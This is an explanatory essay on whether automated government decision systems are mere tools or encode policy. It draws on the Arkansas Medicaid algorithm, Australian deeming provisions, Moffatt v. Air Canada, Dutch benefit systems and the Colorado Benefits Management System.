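# Automated Systems as Agents of Policy, and the Problem of Policy Written into Code

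## What it means for a machine to apply policy

Governments use computer systems to decide who receives a benefit, a licence or a penalty. Australian law has let computer programs make social security decisions since 2001, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). In Sweden, state agencies allocate parental benefits and dental care subsidies without human intervention, according to the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Before such a system can run, someone has to encode the law or policy, which means turning it into instructions that a computer executes. Lawyers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration disagree about whether encoding merely carries out a policy or changes it, and about who is responsible for the result.

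Home care in Arkansas is a useful first case because software took over a decision that nurses used to make. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays there for attendants who help disabled and frail people at home. Until the end of 2015, nurses decided at their discretion how many hours of help each person received. According to a legal aid organisation, the weekly limit was 48 hours in the programme for elderly people and 56 in the one for younger adults. In January 2016 the state merged the two programmes, and the Arkansas Department of Human Services began to set hours by a method called Resource Utilization Groups. An algorithm sorts people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Most people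 can then receive fewer than 40 hours a week, though those who meet special criteria, such as reliance on a breathing machine, can receive more. A group of recipients sued, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

The power to set a person's hours thus moved from the nurse to the people who defined the groups and assigned hours to each, and to the department that adopted the method. Federal officials contributed to this shift by approving the merged programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and one of them later wrote that Arkansas could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The choice also became harder for the public to see. In May 2018 a county judge barred the state from using the method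 until it properly adopted the rule, because the public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change.

### The basic terms

A policy is a public body's settled choice about how to treat people or cases. It may sit in a statute, a regulation, internal guidance or the settings of a computer system. A rule, the most definite form of policy, attaches a stated result to stated conditions, so that anyone who knows the facts can work out the outcome. Discretion is a decision-maker's legal freedom to choose between outcomes based on the particular case. Rules suit software much better than discretion does. The Attorney-General's Department warns that automating a discretionary decision may mean applying fixed criteria to someone whose case should have been judged on its merits.

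An automated decision is an official decision that a computer system makes in whole or in large part. In Australian federal law a decision is, broadly, something final or operative that determines the matter, such as issuing or refusing a licence. A program that only retrieves data for an official to read, without analysing it, does not make a decision. Many systems fall in between. They recommend an outcome or establish facts on which an official later relies, and how much of the decision they make depends on what the official does with the output. Automated decisions need not involve artificial intelligence. Most of the Australian government's systems follow fairly simple rules, such as a formula in legislation for calculating a rate of payment.

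Accountability can loosely mean something close to "good government", but a narrower definition is more useful here. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The consequences can be informal, so ombudsmen also count as forums, although many have no power to punish anyone. Publishing information is not enough, because it does not oblige any particular body to examine it. In Arkansas, the department was the actor and had to answer for its software, the court was the forum, and the order against the method was the consequence.

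Accountability often accompanies delegation. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi) describes it as a counterweight, in which the party that takes on a task or power must answer for how it uses it, sometimes to someone other than the party that delegated it. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll 2020) separates two questions to ask about a computer system, which the word "correct" tends to blur: whether the system follows the rules its makers laid down, and whether those are the right rules. Benefits software can pass every technical test of whether it follows its rules and still apply a rule that no legislature would have approved.

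### Three kinds of system

How easily anyone can answer Kroll's two questions depends on how the system works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It separates classes only when the technical difference changes what people can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic, so a gain in accuracy alone does not create a new class. For locating the policy within a system, the five classes reduce to three: hand-written rules, statistical models fitted to past cases, and systems built on large language models.

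In a hand-written system, programmers write each condition and result of the policy into the code, and the computer applies them to every case. The state platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California work this way. An auditor can in principle read the rules line by line and compare them with the law, although there can be thousands of intersecting rules, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Auditors also need to examine outcomes, because reading the code is not enough to know its effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone whose continuous unemployment exceeds six months. The rule is easy to read and mentions neither sex nor family, but it may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

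A statistical model gets its rules from records of past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its method, logistic regression, gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the facts about a family and the b's are the weights, which a computer calculates to make the formula fit past cases as closely as possible. Officials don't set the weights themselves, but they and their contractors choose which records to use and which outcome to predict, and an agency that acts on a score has to choose the threshold at which it acts. Those choices determine much of the policy. For example, lowering a threshold from 16 to 14 would bring more families under scrutiny without changing the law or the weights.

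The Allegheny model is a glass-box system, because experts can read its weights and see which facts raise a score. Deep neural networks and some other methods produce black-box systems, whose learned logic even experts can't read. Auditors have to test these from outside, by feeding in cases and comparing the results. For example, Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications that alluded to women's colleges or women's sports, but an auditor could not have found the bias in any single line of code. Kroll argues that when designers leave the details of a rule to a learning system, the rule doesn't get even the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they write themselves. This is fully true of black-box systems but only partly true of glass-box systems, since anyone with access can examine their weights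 after training, even if nobody debated them before.

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and that people can direct in ordinary language. Agencies usually take a model from an outside company rather than build their own, and write a prompt, which is a set of instructions for the model. Some of the policy is therefore in the prompt, which the agency can read and publish like any other guidance. The rest depends on how the model interprets the prompt and what it does where the prompt is silent. The agency cannot read this part of the policy, and the model's training data and design are largely outside its control. It can test the system on its own kind of case, and failing to do so can lead to embarrassing errors. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was supposed to help business owners with local regulations, wrongly told them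 that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for testing, because a fluent explanation may not reflect the actual basis of the answer.

A language-model agent doesn't only answer questions. It plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal that someone has set in ordinary language. For example, it might search a database, read the result and use it to choose the next step. Estonia's Bürokratt is an early public example. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that queries government data to handle more complex requests. A reviewer who checks only the final output may miss an improper step, so Rystrøm and colleagues call for monitoring while the system runs, with the means to intervene.

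Research on "AI in government" often fails to distinguish these kinds of system. The same researchers examined 91 widely cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 (55%) gave too little detail to identify the system under study. In 41% of the papers, at least one conclusion went beyond what the system studied could support. These figures are probably too low, since second coders could remove a criticism but not add one. None of the papers studied an agentic system empirically, partly because they were selected by citations, which recent work has had little time to collect. Applying findings about one kind of system to another therefore requires some care, and older findings about "algorithms" may have little bearing on agents.

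### Tool, agent, autonomous

In engineering, a tool is something a person directs at a task. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, and it is autonomous to the extent that it acts without step-by-step human direction. This autonomy comes in degrees and does not require sophistication. A simple program that pays benefits overnight from a formula runs without anyone directing each case, though it has no latitude about what to pay. A language-model agent has some latitude about which steps to take. Developers also use "tool" for any outside program that an agent can call on, such as a search function, so a single system can be an agent, use tools and, on one view, be a tool itself. In the moral sense, autonomy is a capacity for free choice with regard for one's duties. Calling a system autonomous in the engineering sense does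 not credit it with that capacity, and neither does giving it a friendly name. AlgorithmWatch reports that the people who introduced one welfare robot in Sweden named it Ernst and presented it as a digital co-worker.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that policy is made outside legislation is older than the software. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the methods they invent to cope with heavy caseloads effectively become the public policy they carry out. Prison guards, for example, may report inmates for "silent insolence", an offence that depends on what a guard takes to be a dirty look. Lipsky acknowledged that officials above these workers still set benefit levels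 and categories of eligibility, and that at worst the workers fall into favouritism and stereotyping. Even so, he thought society unprepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Later scholars described a shift to "system-level bureaucracy", in which software takes over the discretion that front-line officials once exercised. If Lipsky was right, the nurses in Arkansas were already making policy, and the algorithm replaced them with another set of policymakers.

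A second line of thought came from lawyers who studied the internet. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on network users, alongside those that governments make. Grimmelmann (2005) calls that article the most important precursor of Lawrence Lessig's better-known version, and Katyal (2022) credits it as the backbone of Lessig's theory. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, argued that code regulates. On a website that admits only adults, for example, one design for digital identification lets visitors prove their age and nothing else, while another also discloses their name, address and profession. The designer's choice determines how much privacy visitors have, whether or not any law mentions it. Lessig reasoned that because people write the code, the only open question is whether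 the public has a role in what they choose. His main worry was private firms acting while government stood aside. A benefits agency's code, by contrast, has the state's own authority behind it, and the public often has a formal right to hear about new rules before they take effect. The Arkansas case was decided on that right.

These debates have produced three views of such systems. On the tool view, the system only carries out people's choices, and those people remain the only decision-makers. On the encoded-policy view, the people who specify and write the system make policy, usually without the checks that apply to rule-making. On the delegate view, some systems act on the state's behalf in a way that means they should be subject to the rules used for delegates.

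## The case that the system is only a tool

On the tool view, software doesn't decide who gets a benefit, just as a calculator doesn't decide how much tax someone owes. IBM staff wrote on a 1979 slide that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision, according to the American Philosophical Association's blog (2023). Governments that automate decisions accept that a computer can't be held accountable, but they let it do the work and require a person to answer for it.

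### The argument

A benefits program cannot be the actor in Bovens's definition of accountability, because it can neither justify its conduct nor suffer consequences in a way that would help a claimant. It has no interests, so a court has nothing to take from it. If a judge orders an agency to switch the program off, the burden falls on the agency. A program can't owe anyone reasons either. It can print an explanation, and a language model will readily produce one, but reprimanding the model for a false explanation would serve no purpose. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) argues more generally that law rests on persuading people to behave in ways that keep other people secure, and that AI does not change this, although it changes much else.

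Making software pay for its mistakes would not solve the problem. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. A robot's money would most likely come from its maker or owner, and once it ran out, the people harmed might have nobody left to sue.

People choose the system's purpose, its rules and where to use it. Bryson (2010), a computer scientist, argued this bluntly in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and by "robot" any artificial system that takes in information from the world and acts on it, including a purely digital assistant. She argued that people set such a system's goals directly, or indirectly by specifying how it acquires its intelligence, and that however indirect the process, people decided to build the system.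 In her view, as with other tools, the operator is therefore ordinarily at fault for any damage, although the manufacturer may be at fault if poor workmanship caused a malfunction. Bryson accepts that the system acts, and even calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor", but denies that it can bear moral or legal responsibility. This form of the tool view is therefore compatible with calling a system an agent in the engineering sense.

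Statistical models look like a harder case because no official wrote their rules. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that the computer still decides nothing, because someone planned to look for regularities in the data and the designers selected the matches between inputs and outputs that the model learned to reproduce. The argument is right about a model's purpose but overstates how far people determine its content, since officials in Allegheny County did not set the weights in their model.

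If only people can answer for a decision, then describing the software as the decision-maker lets someone escape blame. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that blaming the computer is one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The excuse is plausible because computers now do tasks once done by people in positions of responsibility, who were the obvious ones to blame when something went wrong. Once investigators have found one explanation for an error, they also tend to underestimate other people's part in it. Nissenbaum compared the computer to the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but has no intentions.

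There is some evidence that people do blame computers. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male undergraduate computer science majors. Of these, 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21%, about six students, consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample is small and three decades old, but the students could be expected to know how programs work.

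Institutions can benefit from the same confusion. Bryson gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, which usually works well and may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station otherwise could. But when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The railway has lowered its responsibility from what a reasonable person could do to what a machine can do, and it decided how much to spend on the machine. In *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), Bryson adds that the public's belief that robots are sentient competitors protects the people and organisations who are the real moral actors.

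### Johnson's more demanding version

Deborah Johnson reached a similar conclusion in *Computer systems* (2006) through the philosophy of action. On the standard account, behaviour counts as action, and so is open to moral judgement, under five conditions. The agent must have mental states, including "an intending to act". The agent must also do something outwardly, the mental states must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers can plausibly meet the last four. For example, a program's internal states can cause a letter to go out, and a family can lose its income as a result.

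Computers fail the first condition. Johnson imagines two men with identical beliefs and desires about a woman, only one of whom picks up a gun and shoots her. The difference between them is an intending to act, which comes from the agent's freedom. Computers lack this freedom, so Johnson concludes that they are not moral agents and never can be. Her argument doesn't justify the "never". Some learning systems do not behave in a fully determined way, and Johnson says only that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy resembles human freedom. That is a reason to withhold the status of moral agent from them now, but not to rule it out for good. This matters little to a benefits agency, because the practical obstacles to penalising software would remain even if the philosophers disagreed.

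Johnson also denies that tools are neutral and that only their users are accountable. She calls computer systems "moral entities" because people deliberately designed them to behave in certain ways. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill the child, but the designer's intentions explain why the mine exploded under pressure, and the soldiers' intentions explain why it was in that field. Johnson therefore wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together. She applies the same analysis to a program that learns for itself how to break into other people's computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but this only means that they are "engaging in risky behavior".

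The two versions of the view assign responsibility differently when an agency buys its software. Bryson starts with the operator, so a wrongly refused claimant would hold the agency responsible first, and the supplier only if the product was defective. On Johnson's account, a supplier may bear some responsibility even if its product works as designed, because the design itself is open to judgement.

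### How law builds the view in

Deeming provisions in Australian federal law fit the tool view closely, because they treat a computer's decision as the decision of a named official. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note*, last updated in March 2026, sets out what such a provision needs. It is a starting point for government agencies and has no legal force.

An agency must first work out whether the computer will make a decision under legislation or only help a person make one. If the computer will make the decision, Parliament must expressly authorise this, and the agency must consult the Attorney-General's Department before giving instructions for a bill. The provision must define which decisions the system may make. The agency should take the Department's advice on decisions that call for judgement, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts, and Senate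 committees will check whether the provision covers any such decisions.

The agency must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. Drafters typically do this with a clause under which a decision made by the operation of the system "is taken to be made by the nominated person". The nominee is usually the minister or a senior official, such as the secretary of the department, depending on who holds the power under the legislation. Where a public body has its own legal personality, the nominee can be the body itself, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person. The agency should also consider what happens when someone substitutes a new decision for the computer's, including whether the new decision is open to merits review, in which a reviewing body can replace a decision with the correct or preferable one.

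Legislation that permits automated decisions is now common in Australia. In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 pieces of primary federal legislation that authorise them, in fields that include migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Parliament added these provisions one by one over more than two decades, and they are inconsistent. Some only authorise automation, while others also include detailed safeguards.

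The wording of these laws gives critics of the tool view an argument. The social security provision of 2001 allows the secretary to arrange for "computer programs to make decisions", and people don't describe calculators that way. Nor does it take a statute to establish that a letter typed on a word processor is the work of the person who typed it. Defenders can reply that the statute fills a technical gap. The law gives a power to an official, but the official never looked at the case, so Parliament has to connect the two. It does so as Bryson would recommend, by attaching the decision to a person.

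A tribunal can reach much the same result without a statute of this kind. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within days, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

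In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

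The case was a small claim against a private company, so it has little direct bearing on public decisions. It also supports the tool view less than it first appears to, because an employer is generally liable for what its staff tell customers. Air Canada would probably have lost even if the tribunal had treated the chatbot as something like an employee. The tribunal firmly rejected the idea that a chatbot, rather than the company that deploys it, is responsible for what it tells customers, but supporters of the delegate view reject that idea too. Holding the deployer responsible also has current support as public policy. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026), a commentary for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, calls for enforceable accountability when agencies use AI, including systems from outside vendors.

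### Liability without knowledge

A deeming provision settles who is legally responsible for a decision, but it can't establish that this person knew about the decision, chose it or could have predicted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require at least that a person had some control over the outcome, was able to know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. A departmental secretary who approves an automated system plausibly has both control and the freedom to act otherwise, since the secretary can usually insist on changes or refuse to use it.

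The argument that the system is only a tool is weakest on knowledge, because the secretary has not seen the individual case and may not understand how the system handles cases of that type. The Attorney-General's Department warns that with machine learning, even the programmers may be unable to give the particular reasons for an outcome. Some philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

The *Moffatt* decision shows that a tribunal can find liability without this knowledge. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and apparently nobody presented evidence about who designed or programmed it either, according to Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm. Moffatt still won, because the tribunal had to decide only whether the airline took reasonable care. That is a good result for a customer who wants a refund, but it would be less satisfactory for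 someone who has lost a disability payment and wants to know why, since nobody in the case explained the chatbot's answer.

Johnson's remark about risky behaviour could justify blaming people for results they did not expect. But Johnson also accepts that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. The two claims fit together if the blame attaches to the choice to use an unpredictable system rather than to each result. This is sensible, but it changes what the official has to answer for. The secretary can explain why the department adopted the system, how staff tested it and why they kept it running after complaints, but may be unable to explain why one claimant lost a payment, especially if the system is a black box. In that case, the tool view gives the claimant someone to sue, but that person cannot give reasons for the decision.

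### Answering for unwatched staff

Defenders of the tool view can fairly reply that officials have always answered for staff they did not watch. No minister ever read every benefit claim. Bryson makes a similar comparison with the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq. Some of the privates there may have been culpable, she writes, but ultimate responsibility lay with the command chain that created the conditions they worked in. The case for holding an organisation responsible is even clearer when it built and owns the system that did the harm.

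The comparison holds for liability, because a claimant shouldn't have to discover which clerk or which line of code was at fault before getting a remedy. It also holds for incentives. After a software failure led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the official inquiry spread responsibility across several functions, from programming to testing, and no individual or team was directly answerable. Kroll suggests that an organisation can avoid this by making its leaders explicitly responsible, which gives them a reason to prevent failures in all the teams beneath them. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter much if a secretary knows little about the software when the law comes into force, because the law gives the secretary a strong reason to find out.

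In one respect software is even easier to supervise than staff, because a manager can have an expert read hand-written code and can run the same test case through it as often as necessary. A manager can't inspect a caseworker's thinking this way, and Lipsky's front-line workers sometimes showed favouritism that their superiors never saw.

The comparison also fails in other ways. A caseworker and her manager are both accountable for her decisions, since the manager can ask her why she refused a claim and discipline her if the answer is poor. When software replaces the caseworker, only the manager is accountable. A caseworker can also report that a rule is producing absurd results, or consider a fact that the form has no box for. A conventional program can only process the kinds of input its designers provided for.

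Scale makes this worse, because a program repeats the same mistake in every case it affects, while caseworkers make different mistakes and each can affect only a limited number of people. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation. A single repeated error is easier to correct than many different ones, but by the time somebody finds it, the nominated official may be answerable for thousands of wrong decisions.

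Comparing software to staff also moves the defender somewhat closer to the delegate view. Unlike tools, staff act on someone else's behalf, within limits and under supervision, and the law has special rules about what an official may hand over to them.

Staff and software also differ in who interprets the rule. A caseworker deciding whether someone made "reasonable efforts" interprets the phrase for one claimant at a time, and a manager can correct her. When an agency automates that decision, a business analyst or contractor may settle the meaning for every claimant while writing the specification. The deeming provision makes the secretary responsible for the result, but it does not require the secretary to read the specification or make it public.

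## The case that writing the code is making policy

Supporters of the encoded-policy view start from the observation that an analyst who decides what "reasonable efforts" means for every claimant is doing something closer to drafting a regulation than to applying one. They can accept that people make all the choices and that a minister or secretary is legally accountable for them. But they object that many of these choices fall to people with no authority to make policy, and that hardly anyone outside the project can see or contest them.

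Statutes leave gaps, sometimes deliberately. A caseworker can ignore a gap until a case depends on it, but a program needs an instruction for every case it will process, so someone has to fill the gaps before the first claim arrives. A government that fills them by regulation normally has to publish the text, and often has to consult the public first, but it may do neither if it fills them in code.

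### From the front counter to the design team

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how discretion moved at two Dutch agencies. One of them, which awarded student grants, was for decades a street-level bureaucracy in Lipsky's sense. Its officials decided which students were gifted and poor enough to receive a grant, and how much each should get. They knew most of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. But they could also be arbitrary. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could afford university.

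Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and at first they only stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. To print decisions from templates, for example, staff had to sort cases into set categories, and they then knew exactly which facts to collect. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer-generated decision, an arrangement that Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law then set out the assessment process in detail. Clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From the late 1990s students increasingly entered their own data, so the clerks began to disappear too. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, where the remaining staff design and link systems, manage production, or deal with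 questions and complaints.

The change was much quicker for speeding fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded number plates, a computer issued the fines, and a missing sign no longer affected the fine.

Bovens and Zouridis see some benefit in this, since a computer can't look out of the window to see who has come by car. But they argue that discretion passed from the officials to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who choose the definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student grants system, for example, encoded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. The case supports their argument because the designers had a legal choice to make, but it also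 shows that a court can overrule such a choice once somebody finds and challenges it.

In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens found that the process had gone further. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people filed each year. In both systems the decision rules had become "virtually untraceable". Staff had added to old software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. The traffic fines agency had housed a small group of software developers in a separate building and left them free to propose changes. Data analysts had gained influence too, for example by finding patterns that suggested whose tax affairs to inspect.

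The same paper notes, however, that some studies found front-line staff kept part of their discretion, for instance through how they entered information. Ministers and senior managers also still had to approve any new application. But formal approval is a weak control if managers can't trace the rules they approve.

### From statute to running code

Schartum, a law professor in Oslo, shows in *Law and algorithms in the public domain* (2016) where designers make choices when they turn law into code. He calls this process the transformation of legal sources. In *From Algorithmic Law to Automation-friendly Legislation* (2016), an article for the technology law society SCL, he describes it as legal decision-making in at least nine steps. Lawyers collect and interpret the sources and write a specification, programmers turn it into a working system, and the agency tests the result and decides whether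 to use it.

The lawyers first have to choose their sources. They need statutes and court rulings, but they also have to decide whether to include the practices that front-line staff tend to develop where official policy is ambiguous or contradictory. Danielle Keats Citron points out in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that a new system might automate those practices too.

Next, the lawyers have to interpret terms that the law leaves undefined. One of Schartum's examples is "week". A claimant who qualifies for three days of a €700 weekly benefit would get €300 if a week means seven days, but €420 if it means five working days. The lawyers must also decide in which order to apply the law's conditions, and whether a claimant has to meet all of them or only one.

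The choice of data can change a definition further. An agency that identifies a "retired person" by membership of certain pension schemes has to choose which schemes count. Schartum expects agencies to favour whatever meaning fits the data they already hold. His example is a Welsh definition of "partner" that includes unmarried couples who live together and "treat each other as spouses". No register is likely to record how couples treat each other, so he drafts an alternative that counts unmarried couples if they have shared a registered address for two years, or share one and have a child together. A computer can check this, but the new definition would exclude a childless couple who moved in together last month. If the check relied on the address register alone, it could also include two friends who have shared a flat for years. Schartum doesn't recommend the new definition. He wants politicians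 to make such choices, because project teams may adopt dubious interpretations to satisfy the demand for automation.

The specification also has to cover details the law doesn't mention, such as rounding. If a formula yields a weekly payment of €83.60, an agency that drops the cents saves €31.20 a year on that claimant, or about €3.1 million if 100,000 people lose the same amount. Missing data needs a rule as well. The Dutch child benefit agency passes a case to an official when the database holds too little information, as can happen when a child is born abroad, but its designers could have chosen to refuse the claim until the parents sent documents. Unusual cases need a default. When a medical provider bills Medicaid for twelve services and state policy generally covers ten, some systems pay for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justify the rest, according to Citron,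 and the provider has to ask for a review.

Programmers can change a rule even when they have a specification to follow. US law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, and a programmer may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit. A form's design can also change a rule. In 2005, people in Florida had to apply for public assistance online and choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for relatives caring for a child, so they could not apply on the child's behalf, contrary to state law, and staff could not override the form.

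To catch such mistakes, staff work through sample cases by hand and compare their answers with the system's. But lawyers can't check the code directly, as Schartum explains in the SCL article, and a large system has so many possible paths that considerable uncertainty often remains. Somebody therefore has to choose which kinds of claimant to test and how much uncertainty to accept before launch. Design decisions can also limit what officials can do afterwards. The law often lets them correct a decision retroactively, but Zouridis and colleagues found that some wrong entries in the Dutch systems could not be deleted, and staff could only attach a note.

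### Hidden quasi-legislation

Schartum concludes that this work may resemble legislating more than applying the law. Lawyers traditionally interpret a law one case at a time, often over decades, and may never reach some of its ambiguities. A project team must resolve nearly all of them in advance, with no real cases to learn from, and its answers decide later cases. He calls the result "hidden" quasi-legislation. Legislatures work largely in the open, but outsiders can't see a project team's interpretations unless the agency documents them. Bovens and Zouridis also treat building and linking systems as a form of legislation, and want parliament to be able to check and adjust it.

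The "quasi" matters because in Norway these systems formally express only the government's view of what the law means, although they bind people in practice. Schartum also thinks that most programs get the law right. His argument is strongest where a statute is vague. If a law gives every child under six a fixed monthly sum, the designers have much less to decide.

Software can also shape the law before anyone enacts it. Norwegian officials have been amending rules to replace facts that call for judgement with facts a computer can look up. In Massachusetts, IT specialists dissuaded officials from benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate, according to a legal services worker whom Citron cites. If a legislature openly adopts a machine-readable definition of "partner", the change is no longer secret, but it still affects who qualifies.

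Canadian scholars have taken up the same problem. Zajko (2024), in *Translating Law and Code in Government*, analyses government systems that make legal distinctions, and asks how their decisions are tied to law and what happens when technology produces legal effects. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that the algorithm itself is not a site of discretion, and that the danger is that automation reduces the discretion the legislature and the public expect officials to exercise. McCann is right that a running program has no latitude over a rule already written, but the people who wrote the rule did have latitude. The argument therefore rules out only a careless version of the encoded-policy view, in which the software itself makes the policy.

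### Rule-making without notice and comment

A US agency that makes a binding rule generally has to publish it, invite comments, and issue a final version that responds to them and explains its basis. Citron argues that programmers bypass this procedure, called notice and comment, when they change a rule while encoding it. In her view, encoded policy fits the broad federal definition of a rule, which is an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy.

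Citron argues that an agency can adopt a new rule without meaning to, because courts look at what agencies do. A federal appeals court once found that an agency had adopted a rule by following a supposedly nonbinding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A program that applies a distorted policy to hundreds of thousands of people is at least as consistent. The exception for "interpretative" rules, which only clarify existing law and don't need notice and comment, is harder to answer. Many of the choices that Schartum describes, such as the length of a week, might qualify. Citron responds only that the opacity of code makes it hard to tell which kind of rule a change has created.

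Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to determine eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and welfare. State programmers wrote the policy into "decision tables", and a contractor built the software that applied them. According to Citron, whose sources include the system's release notes, programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Others denied Medicaid to pregnant women or stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required twenty hours a week.

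The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. Newspapers reported the problem with cancer patients in 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. In 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the federal government for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The state still uses the system and has paid the consulting firm Deloitte $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025).

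Colorado shows how much harm bad encoding can do, but it is an awkward example of policy-making. If a policy is a settled choice, many of these rules were not policies, because nobody chose them. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers embedded wrong rules in benefits systems more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. Many of the Colorado rules also contradicted clear law, so consultation could not have made them valid. Notice and comment might still have helped, since a patients' group reading a draft could have spotted an income limit that did not belong there. And for a woman who lost her Medicaid, an accidental rule had the same effect as a deliberate one. Better evidence that encoding makes policy comes from less dramatic choices, such as the meaning of "retired person", where the text allows several answers and a team picks one.

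The argument has had some success. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, lists it among the legal theories in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). The Arkansas judge accepted a version of it in 2018, although the defect was in the public notice rather than the code.

### The objection from manuals

Governments made policy below the level of statute long before they had computers. Ministry circulars and benefit office manuals often settled what a vague term meant in practice. Secret rules aren't new either. Schartum writes that only Rome's pontiffs knew the technical rules for using its laws until Gnaeus Flavius published them in 304 BC. A sceptic can fairly ask why an interpretation should need new safeguards just because a programmer put it into code.

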